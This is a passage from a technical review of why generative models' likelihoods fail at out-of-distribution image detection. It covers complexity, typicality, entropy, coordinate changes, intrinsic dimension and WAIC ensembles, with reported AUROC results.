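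The researchers then varied complexity while holding everything else fixed. They took images of random noise, averaged the values within square blocks, and enlarged the result to the original size. The block size ranged from one pixel, which left the noise unchanged, to 32 by 32 pixels, which produced a single colour. As the blocks grew, the likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily, although none of the images resembled the training data.

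Serrà and colleagues measured each image's complexity by compressing it with a lossless program such as PNG and recording the file size. File size is related to likelihood because a model that gives a discrete image probability p can in principle encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a higher likelihood means a shorter code. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood across all the datasets was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78.

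A PNG compressor is not trained on CIFAR-10, so its file sizes are a useful baseline. The table compares it with the two trained models, treating a larger file or a lower likelihood as stronger evidence that an image is unlike the training data.

| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against | Glow likelihood | PixelCNN++ likelihood | PNG file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 8.3% | 7.7% |
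| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 52.6% | 48.3% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 62.4% | 41.4% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 59.9% | 35.6% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On MNIST, SVHN and noise, the trained models do almost exactly as well or as badly as the compressed file size. On faces and traffic signs, they do better than the file size by about 20 percentage points or more, so their likelihoods do reflect something of what they learned from CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they conclude that replacing the likelihood with the file size would give almost the same result. Still, when two datasets differ greatly in complexity, that difference has a much larger effect than what the models learned.

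If complexity hides this information, removing its effect should help. Serrà and colleagues subtracted each image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension. With the FLIF compressor, this raised the Glow model's AUROC against SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0%. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 58.2% to 73.6% for Glow and from 52.6% to 53.5% for PixelCNN++.

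### High density without samples

Models trained on photographs generate images like their training data, even when they give a house number 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a photograph. Because a generative model produces images according to their probability, one might expect it to generate mostly house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues checked that their small Glow still generated good samples, and Serrà and colleagues checked their own samples against published ones.

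A model can assign high density to a region and still almost never generate samples from it, because a region's probability is its average density multiplied by its volume. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The density is highest at the centre, about 10¹⁷⁰ times its value at a distance of 28. But nearly all samples lie close to distance 28, the square root of 784, because the region around the centre has so little volume.

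Simple images may occupy a similarly tiny part of the space of possible images. Suppose the region containing house numbers had 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the region containing photographs. Even if its density were 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher, the house-number region would have only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁶ times the total probability of the photograph region, and nobody would ever see a house number among the samples.

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple measure of how much the values in an image vary from one to the next. By this measure, all of MNIST fits inside a region of low variation that takes up only 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of 784-value images. A model could give that region a total probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and the average density there would still be 10⁶⁶ times that of a uniform distribution. Giving up that much probability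 elsewhere would have practically no effect on the likelihood of the model's training images. The calculation shows how a model can assign high density to images it almost never samples, but it does not explain why training puts that density on house numbers in particular.

Volume also depends on how a computer stores the image. Dauncey and colleagues took 20 CIFAR-10 images and calculated how their scores would change if the same distribution were expressed in hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. The changes ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The difference between two photographs' scores can therefore change by more than the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, without any change to what the photographs show. The training gradient is the same under either colour system. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that this may be why likelihood remains a good training objective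 even though its value is a poor guide to whether an image is familiar.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models now generate better images than the flows and PixelCNNs of 2018, but their likelihoods have similar faults. Dauncey and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a Glow on each of four image datasets and tested every model on all four. The training set had surprisingly little influence on which datasets received the highest likelihoods. A nearly fixed ranking would also produce the one-way effect, because a model trained on the top dataset would give its own data the highest likelihood, while a model trained on a lower one would rank other data above its own. For the diffusion models, however, they used only the likelihood of the last denoising step, which restores the finest detail, not that of the whole process.

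The problem may be worst in the last denoising steps. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's complexity strongly affects the ELBO terms from low noise levels. The paper uses this relationship to build a corrected score, much as Serrà and colleagues did with file size.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested a larger and more modern model, a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet that generates images at 256 by 256 pixels. They scored each image by its diffusion loss, an approximation to the ELBO. The model did reasonably well at detecting that images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, were unlike its training data, but it "fails catastrophically" on the Describable Textures dataset, which contains pictures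 of patterns such as stripes. When the researchers added noise to the textures, the model often restored them accurately despite never having trained on them, so a low loss did not show that an image resembled the training data.

Li and colleagues also tested the expectation that better density models would make better detectors. They trained flows of several sizes on CelebA and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on new faces were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point further gains in likelihood made detection worse. In a second experiment, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, then worsened the fit by replacing the estimated covariance, step by step, with a generic one, and detection improved at every step. Neither experiment supports the idea that fitting the training distribution more closely will solve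 the problem.

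## Is the model's ignorance the cause of these failures?

A flow trained only on CIFAR-10 gives high likelihoods to images of house numbers, although it has learned nothing about them. This may be an example of the problem Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato describe, in which a model's likelihoods don't reflect its ignorance. Researchers have also proposed other explanations, some of which would apply even to a model that had learned its training distribution perfectly.

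Someone with a model that matched the training source exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about the source's density. If the model's likelihoods still failed to identify unfamiliar inputs, ignorance of that density could not be the reason.

### Samples lie far from the densest point

In a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, samples fall even farther from the point of highest density than in the earlier 784-dimensional example. The density at the origin is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a distance of 55.4, yet nearly all samples lie within about two units of that distance. An input close to the origin would be a sign that something was wrong, despite its enormous likelihood.

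Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the same thing happens in trained models. Their test relies on the typical set, which contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average over the distribution, the entropy H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, this reduces to ½ |‖x‖² − d| ≤ ε, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The typical set is then a thin shell at radius √d.

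A neural network's entropy has no formula, so the researchers estimate it as Ĥ, the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. For a batch of M new images, they compute

ε̂ = |(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ|θ̂) − Ĥ|

They then draw many batches of the same size from held-out training data and set the threshold so that 99% of these batches pass. For a single image, the test rejects the image if its likelihood is unusually high or unusually low.

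With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It failed when the other dataset had likelihoods similar to those of the training data. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST, a set of letters, almost the same range of likelihoods as FashionMNIST, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches of 25. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average likelihood of new faces was.

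Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, applied the single-image version to a more recent kind of flow, trained with flow matching. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, this version raised the AUROC against SVHN from 10.5% to 79.0% but lowered the AUROC against CelebA from 49.6% to 42.1%. The images it flagged most strongly were mostly simple pictures from CIFAR-10 itself, which varies so much that some of its own images have extreme likelihoods.

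Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which feature of the data one checks. Samples from a high-dimensional standard Gaussian lie at a predictable distance from the origin, and the average of their coordinates is predictably close to zero. The origin is therefore highly atypical by distance but perfectly typical by average. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 lies at the typical distance, but its average is 55 standard deviations from zero.

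Checking more features partly fixes the problem. Bomatter and colleagues run the flow backwards to turn an image into 3,072 noise values, then test whether those values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. This raised the AUROC to 94.6% against SVHN and 67.1% against CelebA. The method uses a single trained model and does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. If typicality were the whole explanation, detection would only require making better use of one model's outputs, not measuring the model's ignorance.

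### Low-entropy data can score higher

The typicality test compares new data with the entropy of the training source. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that the entropy of the new data matters too. If inputs come from a source q, their average log-likelihood under a model p is

average over q of log p(x) = −KL(q ‖ p) − H(q)

The KL term penalizes new data for differing from the model's distribution. The entropy H(q) depends only on the new data and is low when the data vary little. If the model is exact, the training data have an average log-likelihood of −H(p), so the new data score higher whenever KL(q ‖ p) + H(q) is less than H(p).

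Suppose p is the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the model matches p exactly, and q is a Gaussian with the same centre but half the standard deviation. The KL penalty is 977 nats, but the entropy of q is 2,129 nats lower than that of p, so the model gives samples from q a log-likelihood 1,152 nats higher on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to extend this kind of result from averages to individual pairs. Here, it guarantees that a random sample from q gets a higher likelihood than a random sample from p at least 99.8% of the time, so even a perfect model's likelihood is almost as bad a detector as it could be.

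A typicality test would catch this case, but it would miss a slightly different one in which each coordinate of q has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. Samples from q then lie at the same typical distance from the origin as samples from p, so their average log-likelihood is the same, even though the two sets of samples barely overlap. The higher KL penalty exactly cancels the lower entropy.

Entropy is hard to estimate for images, so the evidence for this account is indirect. Some of it comes from corrupting images without changing what they show. Bomatter and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 model to score corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The likelihood detected added Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 100%, but the AUROC was only 20% for blurring and 19% for altered contrast.

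Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changed the entropy directly by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, then scored the noisy images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 100% at a standard deviation of about 0.01. The experiment shows that a small change in the OOD images can reverse their ranking, but it does not isolate the effect of entropy, because noise can also increase the KL penalty. The procedure is also not a usable detector, because they added noise only to images they already knew were OOD.

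Kim and Yoon build a detector by adding noise to every test image, with more noise for images that look less like the training data. They measure similarity with a separate network, pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The method corrected the ranking on ten pairs of datasets, and it worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. This is good evidence that the amount of noise controls the flow's likelihood, but in the noise-only version, all the information about an image's similarity to the training data comes from the separate network.

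If entropy is the problem, comparing two models should help. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that H(q) cancels in the difference between log-likelihoods under the trained model p and a reference model r:

average over q of [log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p)

This may explain why Serrà and colleagues' correction works, since it uses a compressor as the reference model. The correction still depends on how well the reference model fits the new data, and it can perform worse than the plain likelihood. When Bomatter and colleagues used PNG as the compressor, the correction raised the AUROC from 10.5% to 78.2% for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, but lowered it from 98.0% to 72.9% when the datasets were swapped. It also lowered the AUROC from 72.8% to 22.4% for a model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10.

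For a VAE, entropy is only part of the explanation. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) add a term for the mismatch between the encoder's codes and the prior the model assumes for them. The prior can be so broad that it also covers the codes of OOD images, which keeps the penalty on those images small. The researchers propose replacing the prior after training with a distribution fitted to the training codes, but still consider the ultimate cause of the high likelihoods unresolved.

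### A change of coordinates can reverse the ranking

Density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose one person records a value x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so the density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.6 at x = 0.8. If a second person records x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere. If a third records x⁴, the density is 12.5 at the point where x = 0.2 and 0.78 where x = 0.8, which reverses the original ranking. All three people have the same information, because each can convert their recording into the others.

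Building on this fact, Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, propose that with unlimited data and model capacity, whether a point counts as an outlier should not depend on which invertible representation of the data we use. Density thresholds violate this principle. Under mild conditions, some change of coordinates turns any continuous distribution into a uniform one, where every point has a density of 1. A density threshold then treats all points alike, and the typicality test passes every one of them. Other changes of coordinates can rank the points by density in almost any order, even by altering a single dimension.

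The large change in scores that Dauncey and colleagues found came from an ordinary change of colour system, not from a format designed to mislead a detector. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density-based method needs explicit assumptions about what counts as unusual, since the density does not provide them. The argument applies only to continuous data, because renaming the possible values of discrete data, such as text tokens, leaves their probabilities unchanged.

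A change of coordinates does not affect the variance of log-likelihoods across an ensemble. It adds a volume correction that depends on the input and the new coordinates but not on the model's parameters, so every model's log-likelihood for a given input shifts by the same amount. But if every model in the ensemble matched the true data density exactly, the variance would be zero for every input, and disagreement could not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

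### A density is only half of the comparison

Bayes' rule suggests a more general reason why an exact density might not be enough. The odds that x came from another source are

P(OOD|x) / P(in|x) = [p(x|OOD) / p(x|in)] × [P(OOD) / P(in)]

The first ratio on the right compares two densities, but a generative model estimates only one of them, p(x|in). Li and colleagues argue that using this density as a detector therefore answers a different question from the one the user asked. Unlike a single density, the ratio does not depend on the coordinates.

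They illustrate the mismatch with training data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The model is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean μ. When μ = 0, the model matches the training distribution exactly and the AUROC is 85.5%. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model's fit worsens without limit, as measured by KL divergence, yet the AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best any score could achieve.

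The exact model loses accuracy because its score also marks large negative values as likely OOD, though in this example they almost always come from the training source. A very low μ makes the score depend only on how far to the right an input lies. If the OOD data had mean −2, the same bad model would have an AUROC of 7.9%, while the exact model would still have 85.5%. The exact model is therefore a reasonable choice when the direction of the shift is unknown, but it is not the best detector for either shift.

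What counts as a different source also depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign any particular dog a probability a hundred times lower than any particular cat. These probabilities correctly describe the breeds but are useless for detecting animals that are neither dogs nor cats. A model of broader categories would work better, but choosing the categories requires some idea of which differences matter, and more certainty about the frequency of each breed would not help.

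### High density in a thin region

The failures described so far could occur even if the model matched the data distribution exactly. Real models also make errors, and some of these could give images of house numbers high likelihoods while barely affecting the fit to the training data.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, start from the idea that images lie on thin, curved surfaces within the space of all possible pixel values. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of independent directions in which it can change while staying on its surface. Simple images have fewer such directions, so the region around their surface has little volume and can have a high density but almost no total probability.

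They describe a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The first represents familiar data. It is wide in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and thin in the third, with standard deviation ε. The second represents OOD data, has a weight of only δ, and is wide in one direction and thin in the other two. The density at the centre of the second Gaussian is about δσ/ε times the density at the centre of the first. If σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the density is a thousand times higher at the OOD centre, even though only one sample in a million comes from the OOD Gaussian.

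This account also explains why the problem usually does not occur with data that has more intrinsic dimensions than the training data. To give such data high density, a model would have to put substantial probability on it. The model would then generate images of that kind, which trained models do not do.

Kamkari and colleagues turn the idea into a detector with two thresholds. It flags an input if the likelihood is low, or if the likelihood is high but the local intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change in the noise noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they estimate it from the directions in which the model moves slightly noisy copies of the image.

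| Model and training data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 95.1% |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 93.6% |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 65.5% |
| Flow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Diffusion, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.4% | 94.4% |

The AUROCs for the two-threshold method are somewhat optimistic because they are computed with the best pair of thresholds for each false alarm rate, which nobody could choose without examples of the OOD data. Still, the improvement on SVHN is large, and the method does not worsen detection in the direction where the likelihood already works.

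Ignorance may be part of this explanation, even though the detector does not measure it. Suppose one model gives the thin region a weight of 10⁻⁶ and another leaves it out. If none of the 50,000 training images fell in that region, they would be about 5% less probable under the first model than under the second. Unless the prior strongly favoured one model, both would remain plausible after training. Yet they could give very different densities to an input in that region. This is the kind of epistemic uncertainty that premise 3 of Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's argument requires, and comparing the two models would reveal it.

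### Errors that models may share

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the fitted density. They object that the typicality account lets OOD inputs overlap with the training distribution, and assume instead that no image can come from both sources. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that an exact model would then give every OOD image zero density, so the KL penalty in their formula would be infinite and low entropy could not make up for it. Real models give house numbers high likelihoods, so under this assumption their density estimates for house numbers must be wrong.

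It is reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common. Kamkari and colleagues also find this very plausible, but they reject poor fit as the explanation for the failures. They found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to its own samples. A flow's density is exact for its own samples, apart from numerical error. Ranking images by likelihood can therefore fail even when the in-distribution images come from the model itself.

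The two positions are closer than they sound. Maximum likelihood measures error only over the training distribution, so a model can have almost no error by this measure and still assign far too much density to other images. Such a model fits its training data well, as Kamkari and colleagues maintain, but is badly wrong about images of house numbers, as Zhang and colleagues maintain.

This explanation is the most favourable to measuring ignorance. If the training data did not determine the density of house-number images, other models that fit the data equally well might give those images a low likelihood, and the disagreement would be a warning. But the architecture may push all the models towards the same error, and then they would not disagree.

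Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and general ways of turning images into noise. Neighbouring pixels in images of house numbers also have similar colours, so a flow can encode these images efficiently without learning anything about digits. Changing the coupling layers, which transform some of the values using the others, made the flow rely more on image content and improved detection. Kirichenko and colleagues also conclude that properties that help a flow generate sharp images can make it a worse detector.

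Whether this sensitivity to pixels is a defect depends on the task. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) use it to look for faults in imaging equipment that change the picture quality while the objects remain familiar. They train a flow to model an image's fine detail given its coarse structure.

Shared tendencies of this kind are a problem for ensembles. Five flows with the same architecture may all learn the same pixel correlations and give house numbers the same high likelihood. They would then agree because they share a design, even though their training data contained no house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues found that the variance across five flow-matching models trained on CIFAR-10 overlapped heavily between CIFAR-10 images and SVHN house-number images. A Bayesian posterior over the weights of one architecture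 has the same limit, since it compares only densities that the architecture can represent and the prior favours. Exposing a shared error would require comparing models with different designs.

### Detection and ignorance can come apart

The failures on SVHN therefore do not prove the argument about point estimates. Under most of these explanations, even an exact density could fail as a detector, and an exact density leaves no epistemic uncertainty to measure. The argument also does not depend on the failures. Its premise is that one parameter setting contains no record of the other settings that fit the data, which would be true even if the model assigned a low likelihood to every house number.

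Solving the detection problem would also not show how much the model knows. In the earlier example with two measurements, the points (4, 0) and (0, 4) had the same log-likelihood, but the variance across the posterior was about eighty times greater for (4, 0). A typicality test gives both points the same result because it uses only the log-likelihood. The local intrinsic dimension is also the same at both points. A detector could therefore correctly identify where both inputs came from without showing that one likelihood was much less certain than the other.

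More training data can even make OOD detection worse while reducing epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of an image classifier to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and represented uncertainty about that layer's parameters with a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained values. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it was close to that of a single parameter setting. They take this as evidence that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong tool for detection, because unfamiliar inputs can still occur after a model has been trained on plenty of familiar ones.

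The result is a weaker objection to epistemic uncertainty as a measure of knowledge. Uncertainty about the parameters should shrink as data accumulate, so a measure that stayed high would be wrong, even if its AUROC also stayed high. The experiment also concerns uncertainty about labels, which can be low for an image that belongs to none of the classes, whereas a generative model assigns a density to the image itself. Even so, a high AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is at best indirect evidence that a generative model's score measures ignorance. A more direct test would vary the number of training examples of one kind and check whether the score for new examples of that kind falls as the number grows.

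## What does an ensemble of generative models add?

Choi and colleagues, who measured the 7.5% AUROC for a single Glow against SVHN, proposed a score that combines the average log-likelihood across an ensemble with how much the models disagree. With this score and five Glow models, the AUROC rose to 100%, even though the researchers' own analysis suggested that the method should fail.

### Mean minus variance

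Choi and colleagues train five models with the same architecture, starting each one from different random weights. They then compute a new input's log-likelihood under all five models and subtract the variance of the five values from their mean:

WAIC(x) = mean over θ of log p(x|θ) − variance over θ of log p(x|θ)

A low score marks the input as OOD. The variance term penalises inputs whose likelihood varies widely across the five models. Suppose all five models give one image a log-likelihood of −100, while a second image gets −90, −95, −100, −105 and −110. Both images have a mean of −100, but the second has a variance of 50, so its WAIC is −150, compared with −100 for the first.

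WAIC stands for the Watanabe-Akaike Information Criterion, which Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2010 to estimate how much worse a model will fit new data than its training data. In the earlier example of n numbers from a Gaussian with an unknown mean, the total log-likelihood, averaged over the posterior, is about 1 nat higher on the n training points than on n new points from the same source. The variances at the training points also add up to about 1, so subtracting them removes the difference.

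Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato point out that this guarantee assumes the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. An OOD input breaks that assumption, so Watanabe's theory does not justify using WAIC to detect one. Using WAIC this way is a heuristic that needs experimental support.

### Averaging the likelihoods does not help

Nalisnick and colleagues tried a simpler use of an ensemble, averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different initialisations. The results were almost identical to those from one model, and SVHN images still received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images.

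With five models, the log of the average likelihood is never more than log 5, or about 1.6 nats, below the highest log-likelihood. In the example above, it is −91.6 for the second image, on which the models disagree, and −100 for the first, on which they agree. Averaging the likelihoods therefore favours the second image, while WAIC penalises it. Averaging the log-likelihoods would give both images −100 and hide the disagreement.

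In some flows, no choice of weights may be enough to reverse the ranking. Nalisnick and colleagues analysed flows whose volume correction is the same for every image. They approximated the log-likelihood around the average image, which is roughly the same for SVHN and CIFAR-10. SVHN pixels vary less in all three colour channels, and the approximate advantage of SVHN over CIFAR-10 comes out as

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

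The numbers are the differences in pixel variance, the α terms depend on the trained weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the flow's Gaussian. Since squares cannot be negative, SVHN has the advantage whatever the weights, and averaging over more models would not change that. The researchers call the approximation crude, and it does not cover the standard Glow models that Choi and colleagues used, whose volume correction varies between images.

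The size of SVHN's likelihood advantage over CIFAR-10 still depends on the model's weights. Five models could all assign SVHN the higher likelihood but differ in how much higher, and WAIC can detect that variation.

### Five networks in place of a posterior

Watanabe's formula requires samples from the posterior, and Choi and colleagues use separately trained networks as a substitute. They justify this by arguing that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates each update from a small random batch of data, so the weights keep moving among settings that fit well. They cite Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), who treat this movement as approximate sampling from a posterior.

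All five networks train on the same full dataset, so the ensemble captures the effect of random choices during training but not how the model would change with a different sample of images. The procedure also doesn't ensure that networks are sampled in proportion to their posterior probability.

Five values also give only a rough estimate of a variance. If they were independent draws from a Gaussian, the standard error of the estimate would be about 70% of the true variance. Choi and Jang (2018) suggested in the first version of the paper, *Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection*, that adding more models would make the score more robust.

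### Where WAIC improved detection

The revised paper reports these AUROCs:

| Model and training data | Test data | One model | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 7.5% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 75.6% | 99.7% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 | 50.6% | 50.4% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 42.3% | 76.6% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 56.8% | 79.6% |
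| VAE, FashionMNIST | Adversarial noise | 0.1% | 100% |
| VAE, ordinary card transactions | Fraudulent transactions | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The adversarial noise shows most clearly what the variance term can do. The researchers started with random noise and altered it to raise its likelihood under one model. That model then assigned the noise a higher likelihood than real clothes almost every time, but the ensemble ranked it correctly in every comparison. An error specific to one model is easy to catch by comparing its likelihoods with those of the others. Choi and Jang accept that a search against the whole ensemble could plausibly find inputs with both a high likelihood and a low variance.

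The ensemble added nothing for upside-down photographs. Inverting a photograph largely preserves the relationships between neighbouring pixels, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows rely on those relationships. Models that share this reliance would probably assign similar likelihoods to the inverted images.

On credit card fraud, the ensemble barely improved on the single model, which was already a good detector. To catch 95% of the fraudulent transactions, the single model wrongly flagged 15.7% of the ordinary ones and the ensemble 15.2%, a difference of two or three of the 492 ordinary transactions in the test set.

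### How little disagreement WAIC needs

The five Glow models may have differed very little on SVHN, despite the jump from 7.5% to 100%. Nalisnick and colleagues measured a log-likelihood lead for SVHN over CIFAR-10 of 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats per image. If the lead in the ensemble was similar, the variance across models had to be about 2,290 higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 to cancel it. If the models agreed closely on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN would be enough. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is only 0.023 bits per dimension, nearly fifty times smaller than the lead.

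The variance has this much influence because the formula squares differences between log-likelihoods, which are sums over thousands of dimensions. If the same likelihoods were expressed in bits per dimension, SVHN would still lead by 1.075 on the mean, but the variance would subtract only 0.0005, so the ranking would stay wrong. Watanabe's theory requires natural logarithms of the whole likelihood, but its guarantee does not cover OOD inputs, so there is no general reason to expect this balance between mean and variance to be right for detecting them.

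### An ensemble that agreed about noise

A large variance on familiar images can also ruin the score. In the first version of the paper, WAIC did worse than a single likelihood on every test of the FashionMNIST VAE except adversarial noise. The AUROC fell from 40.4% to 14.2% against MNIST, and from 100% to 0% against ordinary random noise.

Choi and Jang traced the failure on noise to the variance term. The clothes had log-likelihoods of about −230 nats and the noise about −300 or lower, so the mean ranked them correctly. But the log-likelihoods varied much more between models for the clothes than for the noise, where they were almost identical. If the variance for an item of clothing exceeds 70, its WAIC drops below that of noise at −300.

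This is the opposite of premise 3 in Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's argument, that models differ most on inputs unlike the training data. Choi and Jang suspected that their models were too similar, and that training one architecture from several random seeds did not make the models' errors independent enough.

In the revised paper, Choi and colleagues report that they fixed the detector by retraining the VAEs with the KL term of the ELBO multiplied by 0.1, which gives accurate reconstruction more importance. The revised results include the 76.6% against MNIST and 100% against random noise. However, the researchers changed the objective after seeing the detector fail on OOD data. Someone without examples of such data might not have known that the first ensemble needed fixing.

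### Why the method should not work

Choi and colleagues were surprised that WAIC succeeded on SVHN, because Glow places SVHN images closer to the centre of its Gaussian than CIFAR-10 images. WAIC, like the likelihood, should give higher scores to inputs near the centre.

The earlier Gaussian example shows why. Suppose the training data are n points from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions with an unknown mean, and their average happens to be 0. The dimensions are independent, so their variances add up:

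Var[log p(x|μ)] = |x|²/n + d/(2n²)

Here |x| is the distance from the origin. The variance is lowest at the origin, where the density is highest. Subtracting it from the mean log-likelihood gives

WAIC(x) = constant − (1/2 + 1/n) |x|²

WAIC therefore ranks inputs by their distance from the origin, exactly as the likelihood does, and has the same AUROC on any test. With 50,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions, the variance between the models is about 0.061 at the typical distance of 55.4 and 0.0000006 at the origin. The variance is thus about a hundred thousand times smaller at a point that almost no sample comes near. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with ten fitted Gaussians, where WAIC fell steadily with distance from the origin.

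WAIC nevertheless outperformed a score designed to detect atypical distances. That score, the distance of an image's code from the sphere of radius 55.4, reached 74.4% against SVHN but only 22.9% against CelebA.

The likely explanation lies in how the five Glow models mapped the images. They placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA at average radii between 42 and 54, all below 55.4. The radii for SVHN and CelebA varied more from model to model than those for CIFAR-10. The Gaussian part of the log-likelihood contains the term −r²/2, where r is the radius. At a radius of 48, changing the radius by one unit changes this term by about 48 nats, which is the standard deviation that seemed necessary for the SVHN result. The volume correction could offset some of this change.

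The Gaussian example doesn't show this effect because its models differ only in their means. Flows also differ in the function that turns images into codes. Training constrains that function on photographs of animals and vehicles, but doesn't directly constrain where it maps house numbers. Choi and colleagues accordingly suggest that the likelihoods of SVHN images are very sensitive to a model's initial weights and architecture settings. Their measurements fit premise 3 better than the results on random noise do.

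WAIC can therefore improve on the likelihood only when the five models' log-likelihoods vary more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. If all five models assigned the same log-likelihood to each image, the variance would be zero and WAIC would equal the ordinary log-likelihood, so it would still be higher for the house numbers.

### Ensembles of discriminators

For generative adversarial networks (GANs), Choi and colleagues compared the outputs of several discriminators instead of several likelihoods. A discriminator learns to tell real training images from a generator's images. Its output reflects the ratio between the densities of the real and generated images, and may be arbitrary for an input that resembles neither.

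Four GANs trained on points from a two-dimensional Gaussian illustrate this. Each discriminator learned a boundary that failed to enclose the data. The boundaries ran in different directions because each discriminator was trained against a different generator. The four discriminators' outputs agreed only in a region around the data, so high variance among them identified points outside that region.

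For images, they trained each GAN, then froze its generator and trained the discriminator for another 4,000 steps. They used the variance of the discriminators' outputs as the score. This score doesn't use a density, so it measures disagreement alone.

| Training data | Test data | One discriminator | Variance across discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 45.1% | 87.1% |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 19.1% | 83.2% |
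| FashionMNIST | Random noise | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 57.2% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 68.3% | 62.3% |

Disagreement among the discriminators, measured by variance, helped a great deal on the greyscale images. It helped less on CIFAR-10, and it was slightly worse than a single discriminator at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN. The Glow ensemble had its greatest success on that pair, so the usefulness of disagreement depends on the kind of model as well as the data.

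### Cost and later standing

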